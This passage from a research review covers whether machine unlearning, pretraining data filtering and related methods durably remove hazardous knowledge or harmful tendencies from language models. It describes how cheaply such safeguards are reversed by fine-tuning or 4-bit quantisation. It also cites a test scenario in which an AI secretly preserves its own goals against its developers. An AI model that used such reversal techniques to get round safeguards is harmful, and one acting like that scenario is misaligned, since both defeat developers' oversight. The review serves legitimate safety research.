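where P(x) and Q(x) are the probabilities that the oracle and the model in training give to the next token x, and the sum covers every token in the vocabulary. The divergence is zero only if the two models agree on all of them. Matching probabilities is a much stricter requirement than giving the same answers, and the divergence came close to zero in both versions.

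As a control, Lee and colleagues trained a third model to imitate the oracle in the same way, but started it from random weights. All three models now behaved almost identically. The researchers then trained each one for 500 steps on the material to be forgotten, at several learning rates, and compared each model's fastest recovery.

At every learning rate, the model that had once known Korean relearned it much faster than the oracle learned it, and the same was true of multiplication and division. The model that had started from random weights learned about as slowly as the oracle, so the imitation training itself had not made models quick to learn Korean. The difference came from knowledge already in the original model's weights. Imitation training had changed how the model used that knowledge without removing it.

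These models were tiny, and half of the language model's training text was Korean. Dangerous knowledge makes up a far smaller share of a real model's training data and may leave fainter traces in its weights, so the gap may not be the same size in real models. But the experiment shows that two models can behave almost identically while their weights contain different knowledge. Lee and colleagues also found that distilling an unlearned model into a new one made the knowledge harder to relearn.

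### How quantisation can bring knowledge back

Unlearned knowledge can return without any further training. Zhang and colleagues applied unlearning methods to 7-billion-parameter models trained on news articles or the Harry Potter books, then quantised the models. With methods that also try to preserve a model's other abilities, the models retained on average 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget at full precision, and 83% after 4-bit quantisation.

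One of the largest recoveries involved the Harry Potter books. The researchers gave a model the beginning of a passage and scored its continuation from 0 to 100 by how closely it matched the real text.

| Model | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Unlearned | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| Trained without the books | 14.3 | not reported | 13.6 |

At full precision, the unlearned model was no better at continuing the text than the model trained without the books, but at 4 bits it came close to the quantised original. On the news articles, two more elaborate quantisation methods, GPTQ and AWQ, gave similar results to simple rounding. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) found the same contrast between 8 and 4 bits in Llama-2-7b.

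Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that unlearning changes the weights very little. Developers use small learning rates and penalise damage to other abilities, so the original and unlearned weights are nearly equal. Quantisation to N bits rounds each weight w to the nearest multiple of a step Δ:

Q(w) = Δ · round(w/Δ), with Δ = max|w| / 2^(N−1)

where max|w| is the largest absolute value in the block of weights that shares the step.

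Suppose the largest weight in a block is 0.8, so the 4-bit step is 0.8/8 = 0.1. One weight is 0.312 in the original model, and unlearning lowers it to 0.308.

- Original: 0.312/0.1 = 3.12, which rounds to 3 and gives a stored weight of 0.3.
- Unlearned: 0.308/0.1 = 3.08, which also rounds to 3 and gives a stored weight of 0.3.

At 4 bits, the change disappears. At 8 bits, the step is 0.8/128 = 0.00625, so the original weight rounds to 0.3125 and the unlearned one to 0.30625, and most of the change survives. If every weight behaved as in the 4-bit case, quantising the unlearned model would produce the same file as quantising the original.

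A small change can also survive 4-bit rounding if it crosses a boundary. A fall from 0.352 to 0.348 changes the stored weight from 0.4 to 0.3. If weights are spread evenly between boundaries, the chance of crossing one is the size of the change divided by the step, or 4% in this example.

In a real model, the chance of a weight crossing a rounding boundary can be much lower. *QUAIL* (Mishra and Mehreen, 2026) compared LLaMA 2 7B before and after unlearning and found that 83% of the weights had not changed. The average change was about 0.00003, while the step between 4-bit values was about 0.268. The ratio suggests that roughly one weight in 9,000 would cross a boundary, which agrees with the paper's finding that more than 99.9% of weights rounded to the same value before and after unlearning. This step is very coarse, and quantisers that set a separate step for each small block of weights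 would preserve more of the changes. But even with a step a hundred times smaller, only about 1% of weights would cross.

These figures also suggest that counting unchanged weights is not a complete explanation. With Mishra and Mehreen's range of weights, the 8-bit step would be about 0.017, and more than 99% of weights should still round to the same value as before unlearning. Yet unlearning largely survived 8-bit quantisation in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. Their quantiser may have used finer steps, or the few weight changes that survive rounding may have a disproportionate effect.

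Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*. They argue that unlearning works only within a narrow region around the final weights, so any large enough disturbance, including rounding, pushes the model out of it. In their measurements, small changes to these weights affected performance on the forgotten material much more than performance on the material to be kept.

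Both explanations may be partly right, but one of Zhang and colleagues' results favours theirs. In the Harry Potter example, unlearning lowered the score from 66.9 to 33.7 on related material that the model was supposed to keep. Quantisation raised it to 51.3, almost the same as the quantised original's 50.5. Rounding back to the original's weights would also repair the side effects of unlearning, which a random disturbance would be unlikely to do.

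A lossy step can therefore erase the small change that hid the knowledge while leaving the knowledge itself. Simple rounding uses only the unlearned model's weights, so the data processing inequality implies that the text the 4-bit copy can reproduce was already recoverable from the unlearned model. The 4-bit copy has lost most of the unlearning, and its holder can't restore that from the copy alone.

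One remedy is to make larger changes during unlearning. Zhang and colleagues proposed a higher learning rate, applied only to the parts of the network most relevant to the forgotten text. Wang and colleagues instead simulate rounding during unlearning and update only a few layers. Wang and colleagues compared both remedies on the news articles at 4 bits. With one common unlearning method, the score on questions about the forgotten articles fell from 50.9 to 34.6 with Zhang and colleagues' remedy and to 33.0 with Wang and colleagues'. Both scores are slightly below the 36.0 of a 4-bit model that never trained on the articles. The score on material the model was meant to keep also fell, from 45.8 to 32.5 with Zhang and colleagues' remedy and to 38.9 with Wang and colleagues'.

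Other recent methods also withstand 4-bit quantisation fairly well. *KUDA* (2026) reports no evident recovery at 4 or 8 bits. With the method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), 4-bit quantisation raised the score on questions about forgotten news articles by 9.4 points to 28.8, which is below the 35.4 of a quantised model retrained without those articles. Surviving quantisation is still weaker evidence of removal than slow relearning, because a method can survive it by making changes too large to round away. The knowledge may remain in the model despite those changes, and further training could bring it back.

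## How durably does data filtering keep dangerous knowledge out of a model?

Data filtering keeps dangerous knowledge out of a model more durably than most unlearning methods do, because little of that knowledge enters the weights. A filtered model, like an oracle model, has to be taught the subject, because further training can't simply uncover hidden knowledge. But in experiments so far, on models of up to about 7 billion parameters, this teaching has been easy for anyone who already has suitable text.

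### A keyword list and a classifier

In the most detailed public test, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (*Deep Ignorance*, 2025) tried to stop language models from learning about biological threats. They targeted proxy knowledge, meaning facts about subjects such as virology that are related to biological weapons but harmless in themselves. They measured this knowledge with the biology questions in WMDP, the benchmark Deeb and Roger also used.

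The filter has two stages. To build the first, the researchers had a language model extract technical terms from about 15,000 scientific papers that WMDP's developers had selected as relevant. They dropped terms that were too common in general biology papers, which left 6,178. Documents with fewer than two of these terms stay in the training data without further checks. They made up 91.58% of the pretraining documents.

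The other documents go to a classifier, a small language model that the researchers trained on about 198,000 labelled documents. It scores each document in chunks, and the filter deletes the whole document if any chunk scores above a threshold.

The strong version of the filter skips the classifier and deletes everything the keyword list flags, which came to 8.42% of the pretraining documents. With the classifier set to a lenient threshold, the filter deleted only 0.94%. Most of the documents the keyword list flagged were probably harmless. In a test set where about 36% of the documents were relevant, the list caught 98% of the relevant ones, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were relevant. Relevant documents are much rarer on the web, so the share of false alarms there should be higher.

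Filtering was cheap. Even when the researchers used both stages on all the data, it added only 0.83% to the computation needed for training.

They then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. They also filtered the last 50 billion tokens, which came from a higher-quality mixture with more scientific text. They trained the filtered models on some of the remaining text twice, so that every model received the same number of tokens.

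### What the filtered models lost

Multiple-choice questions can make a model look more knowledgeable than it is. On the original WMDP biology questions, always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed 405 items that three other models had all answered correctly from the answer options alone. They also ran a version in which the model assigns a probability to each answer without seeing the other options, and the most probable answer counts as its choice.

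The table shows percentage scores on both versions and on MMLU (a broad test of general knowledge), and the average score across four general tests including MMLU.

| Filter | Threat-related questions, options shown | Threat-related questions, options scored separately | MMLU | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.1 |
| Keyword list only | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
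| Keyword list, with the classifier added for the last 50 billion tokens | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |
| Keyword list and classifier throughout | 35.3 | 25.7 | 43.9 | 57.4 |

Filtering hardly changed the model's general ability. Its measured effect on threat-related knowledge differed between the two versions of the test. When the filtered model scored each answer option separately, its results fell to about the level of guessing. When the options were shown together, the strong filter removed only about 42% of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. The remaining advantage could come from documents the filter missed, general biology knowledge, or tricks for choosing between options.

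The filtered models might also have scored lower because they had seen fewer multiple-choice questions about biology. To check this, the researchers further trained an unfiltered and a filtered model on about 99,000 documents of multiple-choice questions, excluding any that the keyword list flagged. Both scores rose by about 2 percentage points, so the gap remained.

Before any further training, filtering was no better overall than circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal activations when it processes harmful text. Circuit breaking did slightly better when the model could see the answer options and slightly worse when it couldn't.

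### Teaching the missing subject

The difference was much larger under further training. O'Brien and colleagues trained the models on the papers WMDP's developers had selected, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. They report that the filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as the models with post-training safeguards.

They also trained the models on unrelated Wikipedia text. This quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' scores on threat-related questions unchanged. Doshi and Stickland had similarly restored unlearned biology knowledge by training on general web text, which suggests that circuit breaking also hides knowledge without removing it.

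The 305 million tokens are only about 0.06% of what the models saw in training. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that reversing the filter would now cost less than $100 in computing time. O'Brien and colleagues accept that someone who can run a hundred training steps can probably run thousands, but they expect finding good text to be harder. WMDP's developers spent more than $200,000 on their datasets and questions, and truly dangerous material should be harder to collect than a harmless proxy. O'Brien and colleagues chose not to publish the documents they filtered out.

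In this experiment, an outside collection of scientific papers reversed the loss, so the result provides little evidence about how well filtering would protect information that is hard to find.

Maiwald and colleagues ran their own experiment on protein language models, which learn to predict missing parts of protein sequences as other language models predict words. They trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the data. Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but had almost no effect on their predictions for other proteins. Further training on the missing sequences restored the lost performance and cost no more than about $80, even for the largest model.

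### Filtering tokens instead of documents

When a document contains one dangerous paragraph, a filter that works on whole documents must either discard the rest of the text or keep the paragraph. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, avoided this choice by filtering individual tokens. They tried to remove medical knowledge, as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge, while preserving biology and everything else. Their models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters.

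To get examples of medical tokens, they first ran an existing language model on a sample of documents and used a tool that breaks the model's internal activations into thousands of features, many of which correspond to a recognisable topic. They labelled a token medical if it strongly activated at least two medical features, then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one. They trained a smaller classifier that needed less compute on these labels, then ran it on the whole training corpus.

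Token filtering took two forms. In loss masking, the model still reads a medical token as context but is never trained to predict it. Removal also replaces the token with a placeholder, so the model doesn't see it. For the same reduction in medical ability, token filtering reduced the model's ability in biology less than document filtering did.

Rathi and Radford calculated a compute slowdown, which is how many times as much training computation a filtered model needs as an unfiltered one to reach the same prediction error on medical text. For the 1.8-billion-parameter models, the slowdown was about 30 with document filtering and more than 7,000 with token removal.

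These slowdowns can be converted to model sizes. Rathi and Radford increased the training data roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, so computation grew with about the square of model size. A 30-fold slowdown therefore corresponds to an unfiltered model about 5.5 times smaller, with some 330 million parameters, and a 7,000-fold slowdown to one about 84 times smaller, with some 21 million. The smallest models in the study had 61 million parameters, so the 7,000 figure seems to be extrapolated below the range they measured.

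The slowdown grew with model size because error on medical text fell more slowly with extra computation in filtered models. If the error is A·C^(−a) without filtering and B·C^(−b) with it, setting the two equal gives

C/C′ = (B/A)^(1/a) · C^(1 − b/a)

Because b is smaller than a, the slowdown increases with C. If b were half of a, for example, a hundred times as much computation would make the slowdown ten times as large. But the filtered model still improves, so a growing slowdown doesn't mean that its medical ability will stay below some fixed level.

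Other tests gave similar results. The largest filtered models did about as well as guessing on two sets of medical exam questions, but did not do noticeably worse in subjects outside biology and medicine. Another language model graded answers to open-ended health questions and rated those from the token-filtered models about a tenth as correct as those from the unfiltered model.

Token filtering also made it easier to teach the model to decline medical questions. After the same refusal training, the token-filtered model declined them about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without declining noticeably more of the other questions. The document-filtered model declined ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford suggest that the token-filtered model only has to distinguish familiar material from unfamiliar. Filtering aimed at behaviour such as toxicity is a different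 problem, because the words are familiar.

*Bergson* (2026), which introduces software for tracing a model's abilities to its training data, gives another reason to look at individual tokens. It tested the software on a strongly filtered model from O'Brien and colleagues that had been trained further on 130 million tokens, mostly from the relevant papers. Filtering out the tokens the software rated most influential raised the model's error on threat-related questions by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for random tokens. If influence is this concentrated, a filter that finds the right tokens could delete much less text.

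### Slowdown and the cost of reversal

The 7,000-fold slowdown is a comparison of how efficiently two models learned medicine during pretraining, when one of them saw very little medical text. It doesn't measure the effort needed to reverse the filter, because someone who trains the finished model directly on medical text can teach it the subject much faster.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, trained models filtered in each of the two ways on medical research papers until the models predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. They also applied the unlearning method RMU to the document-filtered models. The table shows how many thousands of training tokens each model needed to reach that point.

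| Parameters | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | Document filtering with suppression during pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 130 | 160 | 170 | 390 |
| 224 million | 120 | 180 | 170 | 470 |
| 521 million | 120 | 180 | 160 | 1,580 |
| 1.03 billion | 100 | 230 | 150 | 2,090 |

At the largest model size, training on 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, was enough to reverse document filtering by this measure. O'Brien and colleagues' figure was 305 million, about 3,000 times higher. Their models were larger, but the gap is probably mainly because the two studies measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi's target came from an unfiltered model with no extra training on research papers, so a filtered model could catch up partly by learning how such papers are written, without learning much medicine. O'Brien and colleagues tested knowledge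 of particular facts, which take longer to learn.

The last column shows Glarou and Jaggi's proposed method. After every 50 ordinary training steps, the model takes one step that makes it worse at predicting some of the medical documents that the filter removed. At 1.03 billion parameters, this made the filter about 20 times harder to reverse than document filtering alone. General text prediction barely worsened, although prediction of biology text worsened somewhat more than with filtering alone.

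Suppression seems to leave the network in a state that makes medicine hard to learn. Missing knowledge alone can't explain this resistance, because a model that had never seen the documents would learn about as fast as the document-filtered one. As with other methods that obstruct training, someone might find a better way to train the model, although Glarou and Jaggi chose the learning rate and schedule that worked fastest against each method.

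O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding documents with false information about biological threats to the training data, but this did not clearly improve on filtering alone. In several tests it even raised the model's score, perhaps because text that merely sounded like biology helped the model choose between answers.

It isn't clear whether filtering is easier or harder to undo in larger models. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, larger models needed a smaller share of their original training to recover the filtered knowledge. In Maiwald and colleagues' protein models, the larger ones needed a larger share. This may be partly because Maiwald and colleagues trained every model on the same number of tokens, while Rathi and Radford gave larger models more data.

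### Knowledge supplied in the prompt

Filtering doesn't stop a model from using information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. When the relevant abstract was in the prompt, the filtered models answered well. Circuit breaking made it harder for a model to use the abstract, so the researchers recommend combining the two methods. But no combination they tested held up when a model was both trained further and given the abstract.

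This limit matters more now that many AI systems can search the web. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can find a document through a search tool could also read it without the model's help. Their reply is strongest when the document answers the question directly, and weaker when the model can combine several documents or explain them to someone who wouldn't otherwise understand them. Their test did not measure either kind of help.

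The same limit can be useful to a company that keeps its weights private. The company could give trusted users a version of the model connected to a database of sensitive research, and give everyone else the model without the database. Rathi and Radford add that a model without the background knowledge would have to reason at greater length about a dangerous task, which would give monitoring systems more text to check.

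### Missed documents and narrow topics

Every filter misses something. When Rathi and Radford deliberately added errors to their classifier's labels, even low error rates made filtering much less effective. Deleting more text than necessary can compensate, but it somewhat weakens the model's other abilities. They also note that GPT-2, an early language model, picked up some French from short phrases scattered through English documents. A filter that removed only whole French documents would have left those phrases in place.

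Larger training sets may make this worse. If a filter misses a fixed share of the relevant documents, more of them get through as the training set grows, and Allen-Zhu and Li found that models store more about a fact when they see it more often. Rathi and Radford warn that filtering could become less effective again in very large models, which might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that remain. Their results show no such reversal, but the largest model they tested had only 1.8 billion parameters.

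O'Brien and colleagues' results also don't show how well filtering works in languages other than English, because they used an English collection and a list of mainly English terms. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes filtering as effective against some unwanted capabilities, but the difficulties it lists include the internet's many languages, cost, filtering errors and that whether a text is harmful depends on its context.

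Filtering also seems to work better on a whole field than on a narrow topic within it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) concludes from the published work that filtering entire fields of science or engineering can build more durable safeguards, while filtering more specialised scientific topics does not. However, it cites only one study of specialised topics, by Wei and colleagues, so the comparison is between experiments that used different models, subjects and filters.

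A plausible reason for the difference, though, is that a model that has learned most of virology already has the vocabulary and background for any narrow topic within it, so a few missed documents or a little further training could supply the rest. The background is harder to remove without losing useful knowledge. Casper and colleagues write that nobody yet knows how well filtering can work in cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

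### Inferring what the filter removed

A model might also work out missing facts from text that the filter allowed. Casper and colleagues treat this as an open question and cite earlier studies in which language models combined scattered clues from their training data into general knowledge that no single document stated. No one seems to have directly tested whether a model can reconstruct hazardous knowledge this way after filtering.

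The closest evidence comes from the protein models. Maiwald and colleagues tested how well these models predicted the effects of mutations in viral proteins, using the rank correlation between predictions and laboratory measurements. Without filtering, the correlation rose by 0.196 from the smallest model to the largest. In models trained without viral proteins, it rose by 0.071, or 36% as much (95% confidence interval 13% to 60%). The filtered models' improvement must have come almost entirely from non-viral proteins, some of which are closely related to viral ones.

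Proteins follow shared physical rules, so what a model learns about one kind of protein can apply to another. An arbitrary fact, such as which mutation a particular experiment found, is harder to infer from other knowledge. In O'Brien and colleagues' experiment, the filtered models did no better than guessing when they had to score each answer separately, so they had evidently inferred few of the missing facts from ordinary biology. These models were weak by current standards, and a model that reasons better might infer more.

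### What developers report

Developers often report that they filter training data for safety but rarely publish enough detail for others to judge the result. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues found that Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had all mentioned filtering harmful content from pretraining data, but none had said precisely what or how much they removed, how they removed it, or how they measured success. In 2026, Casper and colleagues made a similar complaint about model cards, the documents developers publish to describe their models.

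In research published separately from Anthropic's model reports, Chen and colleagues at the company trained classifiers in 2025 to find and remove documents related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Rathi, who is also affiliated with Anthropic, and Radford describe the method as highly effective at suppressing capabilities related to such weapons. Their work extends the method to filtering tokens, but uses only medicine as a substitute for weapons knowledge.

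Casper and colleagues report a less encouraging result from OpenAI, where Wallace and colleagues found that one form of filtering was ineffective on gpt-oss, the company's family of open models. Casper and colleagues take this as a sign that the outcome may depend on details of the method, but too little has been published to compare those details.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes data filtering for Beam, an open model with about 501 billion parameters trained on 23.8 trillion tokens. The company removed duplicate text, sexual and other not-safe-for-work content, and personal information. It leaves filters for individual harms to future models. The company reports that Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests, but this measures the model's behavior after safety training and doesn't show what the filter kept out.

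Developers of biological models have measured the effect of filtering more directly. Maiwald and colleagues recount that the team behind ESM3-open, a protein model, excluded a large set of viral proteins and found that predictions of mutation effects became substantially worse for viral proteins but barely changed for others. The developers of Evo 2, a DNA model, excluded the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells. Another group later trained Evo 2 on some of the missing genomes and improved several of the affected abilities. But without an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, nobody knows how much of the original loss this training reversed.

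## Does removing harmful examples from the training data make a model behave more safely?

Removing harmful examples makes some models behave more safely before any safety training, but it can also make later safety training less effective. In experiments on language models with about 1 to 7 billion parameters, adding good examples usually helped more than removing harmful ones.

The worry about filtering is that a model has to recognise harm to avoid it. A moderator who had never seen a particular slur wouldn't know to delete it, and a model trained only on clean text may have the same problem.

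### Adding toxic text to clean data

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* by adding toxic text to clean training data. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about 1 billion parameters, each on the same amount of filtered web pages (roughly 20 billion tokens) plus a different amount of posts from 4chan, a forum known for abusive discussion. The 4chan posts made up between 0% and 25% of the data, in steps of 5 percentage points.

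The researchers had each model continue 3,000 prompts from each of two standard collections, Toxigen and Real Toxicity Prompts. An automatic rater, Perspective API, scored the continuations for toxicity from 0 to 100. The researchers repeated the test with steering, which changes a model's internal activations while it writes but not its weights. They found directions in the activations that separate toxic from harmless text, then shifted the activations away from toxicity.

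The table compares the clean model with the one trained on 10% toxic data. The last two columns show the error in predicting ordinary text, which rises if steering damages the model's general ability.

| Steering | Toxigen, clean data | Toxigen, 10% toxic data | Real Toxicity Prompts, clean data | Real Toxicity Prompts, 10% toxic data | Error, clean data | Error, 10% toxic data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
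| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Weak | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

The model trained on 4chan data was more toxic than the clean model without steering, but less toxic with any amount of steering. Strong steering damaged it more, but weak steering was enough to bring its Toxigen score below that of the strongly steered clean model, with a much smaller increase in prediction error. The benefit peaked at 10% toxic data. Above that, the steered models became more toxic again, though they remained less toxic than the clean one.

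Other kinds of post-training gave results in the same direction. After training on preference ratings produced by another AI model, the Toxigen score was 38.9 for the clean model and 27.5 for the model with 10% toxic data. After fine-tuning on example answers, the scores were nearly the same, at 39.3 and 37.6. In a test of 200 prompts optimised to provoke harmful answers, strong steering cut the prompts' success rate to 46% for the clean model and 38.5% for the model with toxic data, a gap small enough to arise by chance.

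Li and colleagues explain the steering result by how a network represents concepts. A network has fewer dimensions than concepts, so the concepts have to share directions. The entanglement of concept i is

E_i = max |v_i · v_j| over all other concepts j

where v_i is the direction, of length 1, that represents concept i. An entanglement of 0 means that the direction is perpendicular to all the others, and 1 means that it coincides with another. If toxicity is rare in the data, its direction may overlap with those of unrelated concepts, and steering against it then damages them too.

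In tiny networks trained on artificial sequences, adding more examples of a rare feature did make it less entangled. The evidence from the Olmo models is less direct. When 4chan text made up a quarter of the training data, simple classifiers that read the models' activations were about one percentage point more accurate, on average, at identifying toxic text. Their accuracy rose much more in a few parts of the network, and steering relies on the parts where they are most accurate. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove that lower entanglement caused the better steering.

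### Filtering or rewriting harmful web pages

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) studied refusal instead of toxicity. They rated web text from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful), trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different selections of it, and gave the models the same kind of safety training. Because even harmless further training can weaken refusal, they then trained each model on school mathematics problems and measured how often it complied with harmful requests.

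| Pretraining data | Harmful requests the model complied with |
|---|---|
| All the original text | 38.8% |
| Only text rated 0 | 43.8% |
| Adding rewritten versions of text rated 1 to 3 | 33.6% |
| Also adding dialogues that refuse requests based on text rated 4 or 5 | 25.1% |
| Also adding moral lessons based on those dialogues | 20.0% |

Filtering alone made the model comply with harmful requests more often. Rewriting kept the subject matter but changed how the text presented it. For example, a page showing a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains that history to a child.

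These results don't isolate the effect of exposure to harmful subjects. The last two additions are a form of safety training moved into pretraining, so they would be expected to strengthen refusal. The rewritten pages are better evidence that exposure helps, although they also include explanations of why the material is harmful. The 5-point increase from filtering alone is small compared with the 24-point fall from all the additions.

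Right after safety training, a model trained on the original text and one trained with the full set of additions both complied with very few harmful requests. The large difference between them appeared after the mathematics training, so the pretraining data mainly affected how well refusal lasted through later training.

Maini and colleagues also labelled harmful text by inserting a special tag throughout it, so that the model learned to predict the tag near such material. When the model wrote an answer, a search procedure dropped the half of candidate continuations most likely to lead to the tag. Combined with the other additions, this reduced compliance to about 8% after the mathematics training. When they introduced the tag only in fine-tuning, compliance was about 30%. Deleting all the harmful text would make this method impossible, because the model would have no examples from which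 to learn what the tag means.

O'Brien and colleagues used different attacks to retest two of these models, one trained on the original text and one on filtered text. The filtered model was slightly more resistant to further training on harmful answers, but substantially more vulnerable to prompts containing examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues warn that results from such small models may not hold for large ones.

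### A possible difference between knowledge and propensity

These results seem to conflict with O'Brien and colleagues' own success in filtering out knowledge about biological threats. They suggest that the results differ because filtering works well against precise knowledge, which a model can learn only from a small share of its documents, but poorly against tendencies such as toxicity or compliance, which don't depend on precise facts.

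Removing harmful examples may limit what a model knows without making it less willing to comply with harmful requests. Someone who has never read a particular virology paper can't state its findings, but harmless text is full of questions followed by helpful answers. A model could learn from that text to do whatever a user asks, even when the request is harmful.

O'Brien and colleagues present the idea as speculation, and comparing the existing studies can't show whether it is correct, because they used models of different sizes, different filters and different measures of success. The idea also combines two properties, how precise the content is and how few documents contain it, and either could explain the results.

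An experiment could distinguish between the two explanations by planting invented facts and an unusual habit, such as boasting, in the training data. Each would appear in many documents in some versions of the data and in few in others. Researchers would train models of the same size with and without those documents, then measure how much further training it takes to teach the missing fact or habit. If the hypothesis is right, leaving out the documents should delay learning the facts much more than learning the habit, even when both appeared equally often. If a rare habit is as hard to restore as a rare fact, the number of documents is the better explanation.

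### Writing about AI

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) found that filtering can reduce an unwanted propensity. The study examined whether models behave badly partly because their training data contains so much text about AI systems that behave badly. Its models had 6.9 billion parameters, as did O'Brien and colleagues' models.

For one model, the researchers filtered out most discussion of AI and negative portrayals of other intelligent non-human characters, which removed about 9% of the pretraining documents. For two others, they kept the original data and added generated documents, about 1% of the tokens, in which an AI system faced a high-stakes choice. The AI chose a harmful action in the documents added for one model and a safe action in those added for the other.

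The test had 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering two actions. In one question, an AI system designing its successor can follow its developers' goals or secretly preserve its own. The table shows how often the models chose the harmful action before post-training. The researchers had written documents about situations like those in the main questions, but not about the situations in the held-out questions.

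| Pretraining data | Main questions | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Harmful examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Safe examples added | 9% | 6% |

Filtering helped, but adding safe examples helped far more. Many of the safe examples describe an AI system considering and rejecting a harmful action, so they include the kind of reasoning that a filter would remove.

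All the models then went through the same post-training. When the prompt told them to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model still chose the harmful action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model with safe examples. The filtered model also remained substantially worse than the model with safe examples.

The model trained on extra harmful examples was safer after post-training than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest this may be the effect Li and colleagues described, in which early exposure makes a behaviour easier to train away. Adding harmful examples isn't a reliable protection, because some models that received them only late in pretraining stayed worse after post-training.

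Choosing between two written options is very different from acting safely over a long task, and pretraining was too expensive to repeat. Models trained with the added examples also had average scores 2 to 4 percentage points lower on general tests.

### Unsafe images

In image generators, removing harmful examples can help without making a model safe. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained 1.2-billion-parameter text-to-image models, varying the share of unsafe images in the training data. They tested each model on 10,000 prompts, 9,000 of them intended to elicit unsafe images.

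| Unsafe images in the training data | Unsafe images among the outputs |
|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% |
| 5% | 25.5% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% |

On the 1,000 ordinary prompts, every model produced about 1% unsafe images, so filtering made a difference only when the prompt asked for trouble.

The remaining 16.6% could have come from unsafe images that the filter missed. To check, Friedrich and colleagues removed every image that any of four automatic raters considered unsafe, and the figure was still 13.6%. Training on filtered real photographs instead of generated images raised it to 23.1%. The researchers conclude that the models probably combine harmless elements into unsafe images.

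Part of the risk came from outside the image data, from the text encoder, a separate network trained earlier that converts the prompt into numbers. When the filtered model used an encoder designed for safety, 9.6% of its images were unsafe.

Filtering had a clear effect on nudity and sexual content but little on hate or self-harm. A model needs to have seen nudity to draw it well, but it can produce a hateful image by combining ordinary things. O'Brien and colleagues propose a similar distinction between precise knowledge and propensity, although Friedrich and colleagues suggest that the text encoder may explain why filtering affected some kinds of content more than others.

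Further training on entirely safe photographs and artwork made every model less safe. The filtered model's unsafe rate rose from 16.6% to 25.3%, the largest increase among the models trained on about 8 million images, but it remained the safest of them. Friedrich and colleagues didn't train the models to refuse or steer them away from unsafe images, so we can't tell from the study whether filtering would have made that kind of training harder.

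### Whether the protective ability is lost for good

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, found no sign that a model trained mostly on safe text struggles to learn safe behavior afterwards. Such a model should struggle if filtering permanently removed the ability to behave safely. They introduced Maini and colleagues' rewritten pages and refusal dialogues at the start of training, after 20% or 60% of the 600 billion tokens, or never. Until then, they trained the models only on safe text.

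With ordinary text generation, the base model trained only on safe text was the least safe. The models that received the additions after 20% or 60% of training were the safest. A model could therefore still learn to behave more safely even after 360 billion tokens of safe text.

Starting at the beginning did make harmful and safe text easier to tell apart using the model's activations, and it worked best with the tag-based search. But the models that separated the two kinds of text most clearly weren't the safest in ordinary use, so recognising harmful text better doesn't necessarily make a model behave more safely.

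Tice and colleagues also found that safe examples still helped when they were added late in pretraining. After post-training, a model that received them only in the final 1 billion tokens of pretraining chose the harmful action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for a model that received them throughout. Circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's activations on harmful material, was also effective when O'Brien and colleagues applied it to Maini and colleagues' filtered model.

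Rathi and Radford provide the strongest counter-evidence. Removing medical tokens from the training data of their 1.8-billion-parameter model made it easier to teach the model to decline medical questions. Other filtering methods didn't have this benefit. A model that could read medical tokens but wasn't trained to predict them declined slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered model, and the model trained with whole documents removed struggled to tell which questions to decline.

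Classifiers reading the filtered models' activations distinguished medical from other text nearly as well as in unfiltered models, but were worse at distinguishing subjects within medicine, such as neurology and infectious disease. A filtered model might therefore learn to decline all medical questions but not to decline only some of them. Rathi and Radford see no conflict with the findings on toxicity, because toxic text mostly uses familiar words.

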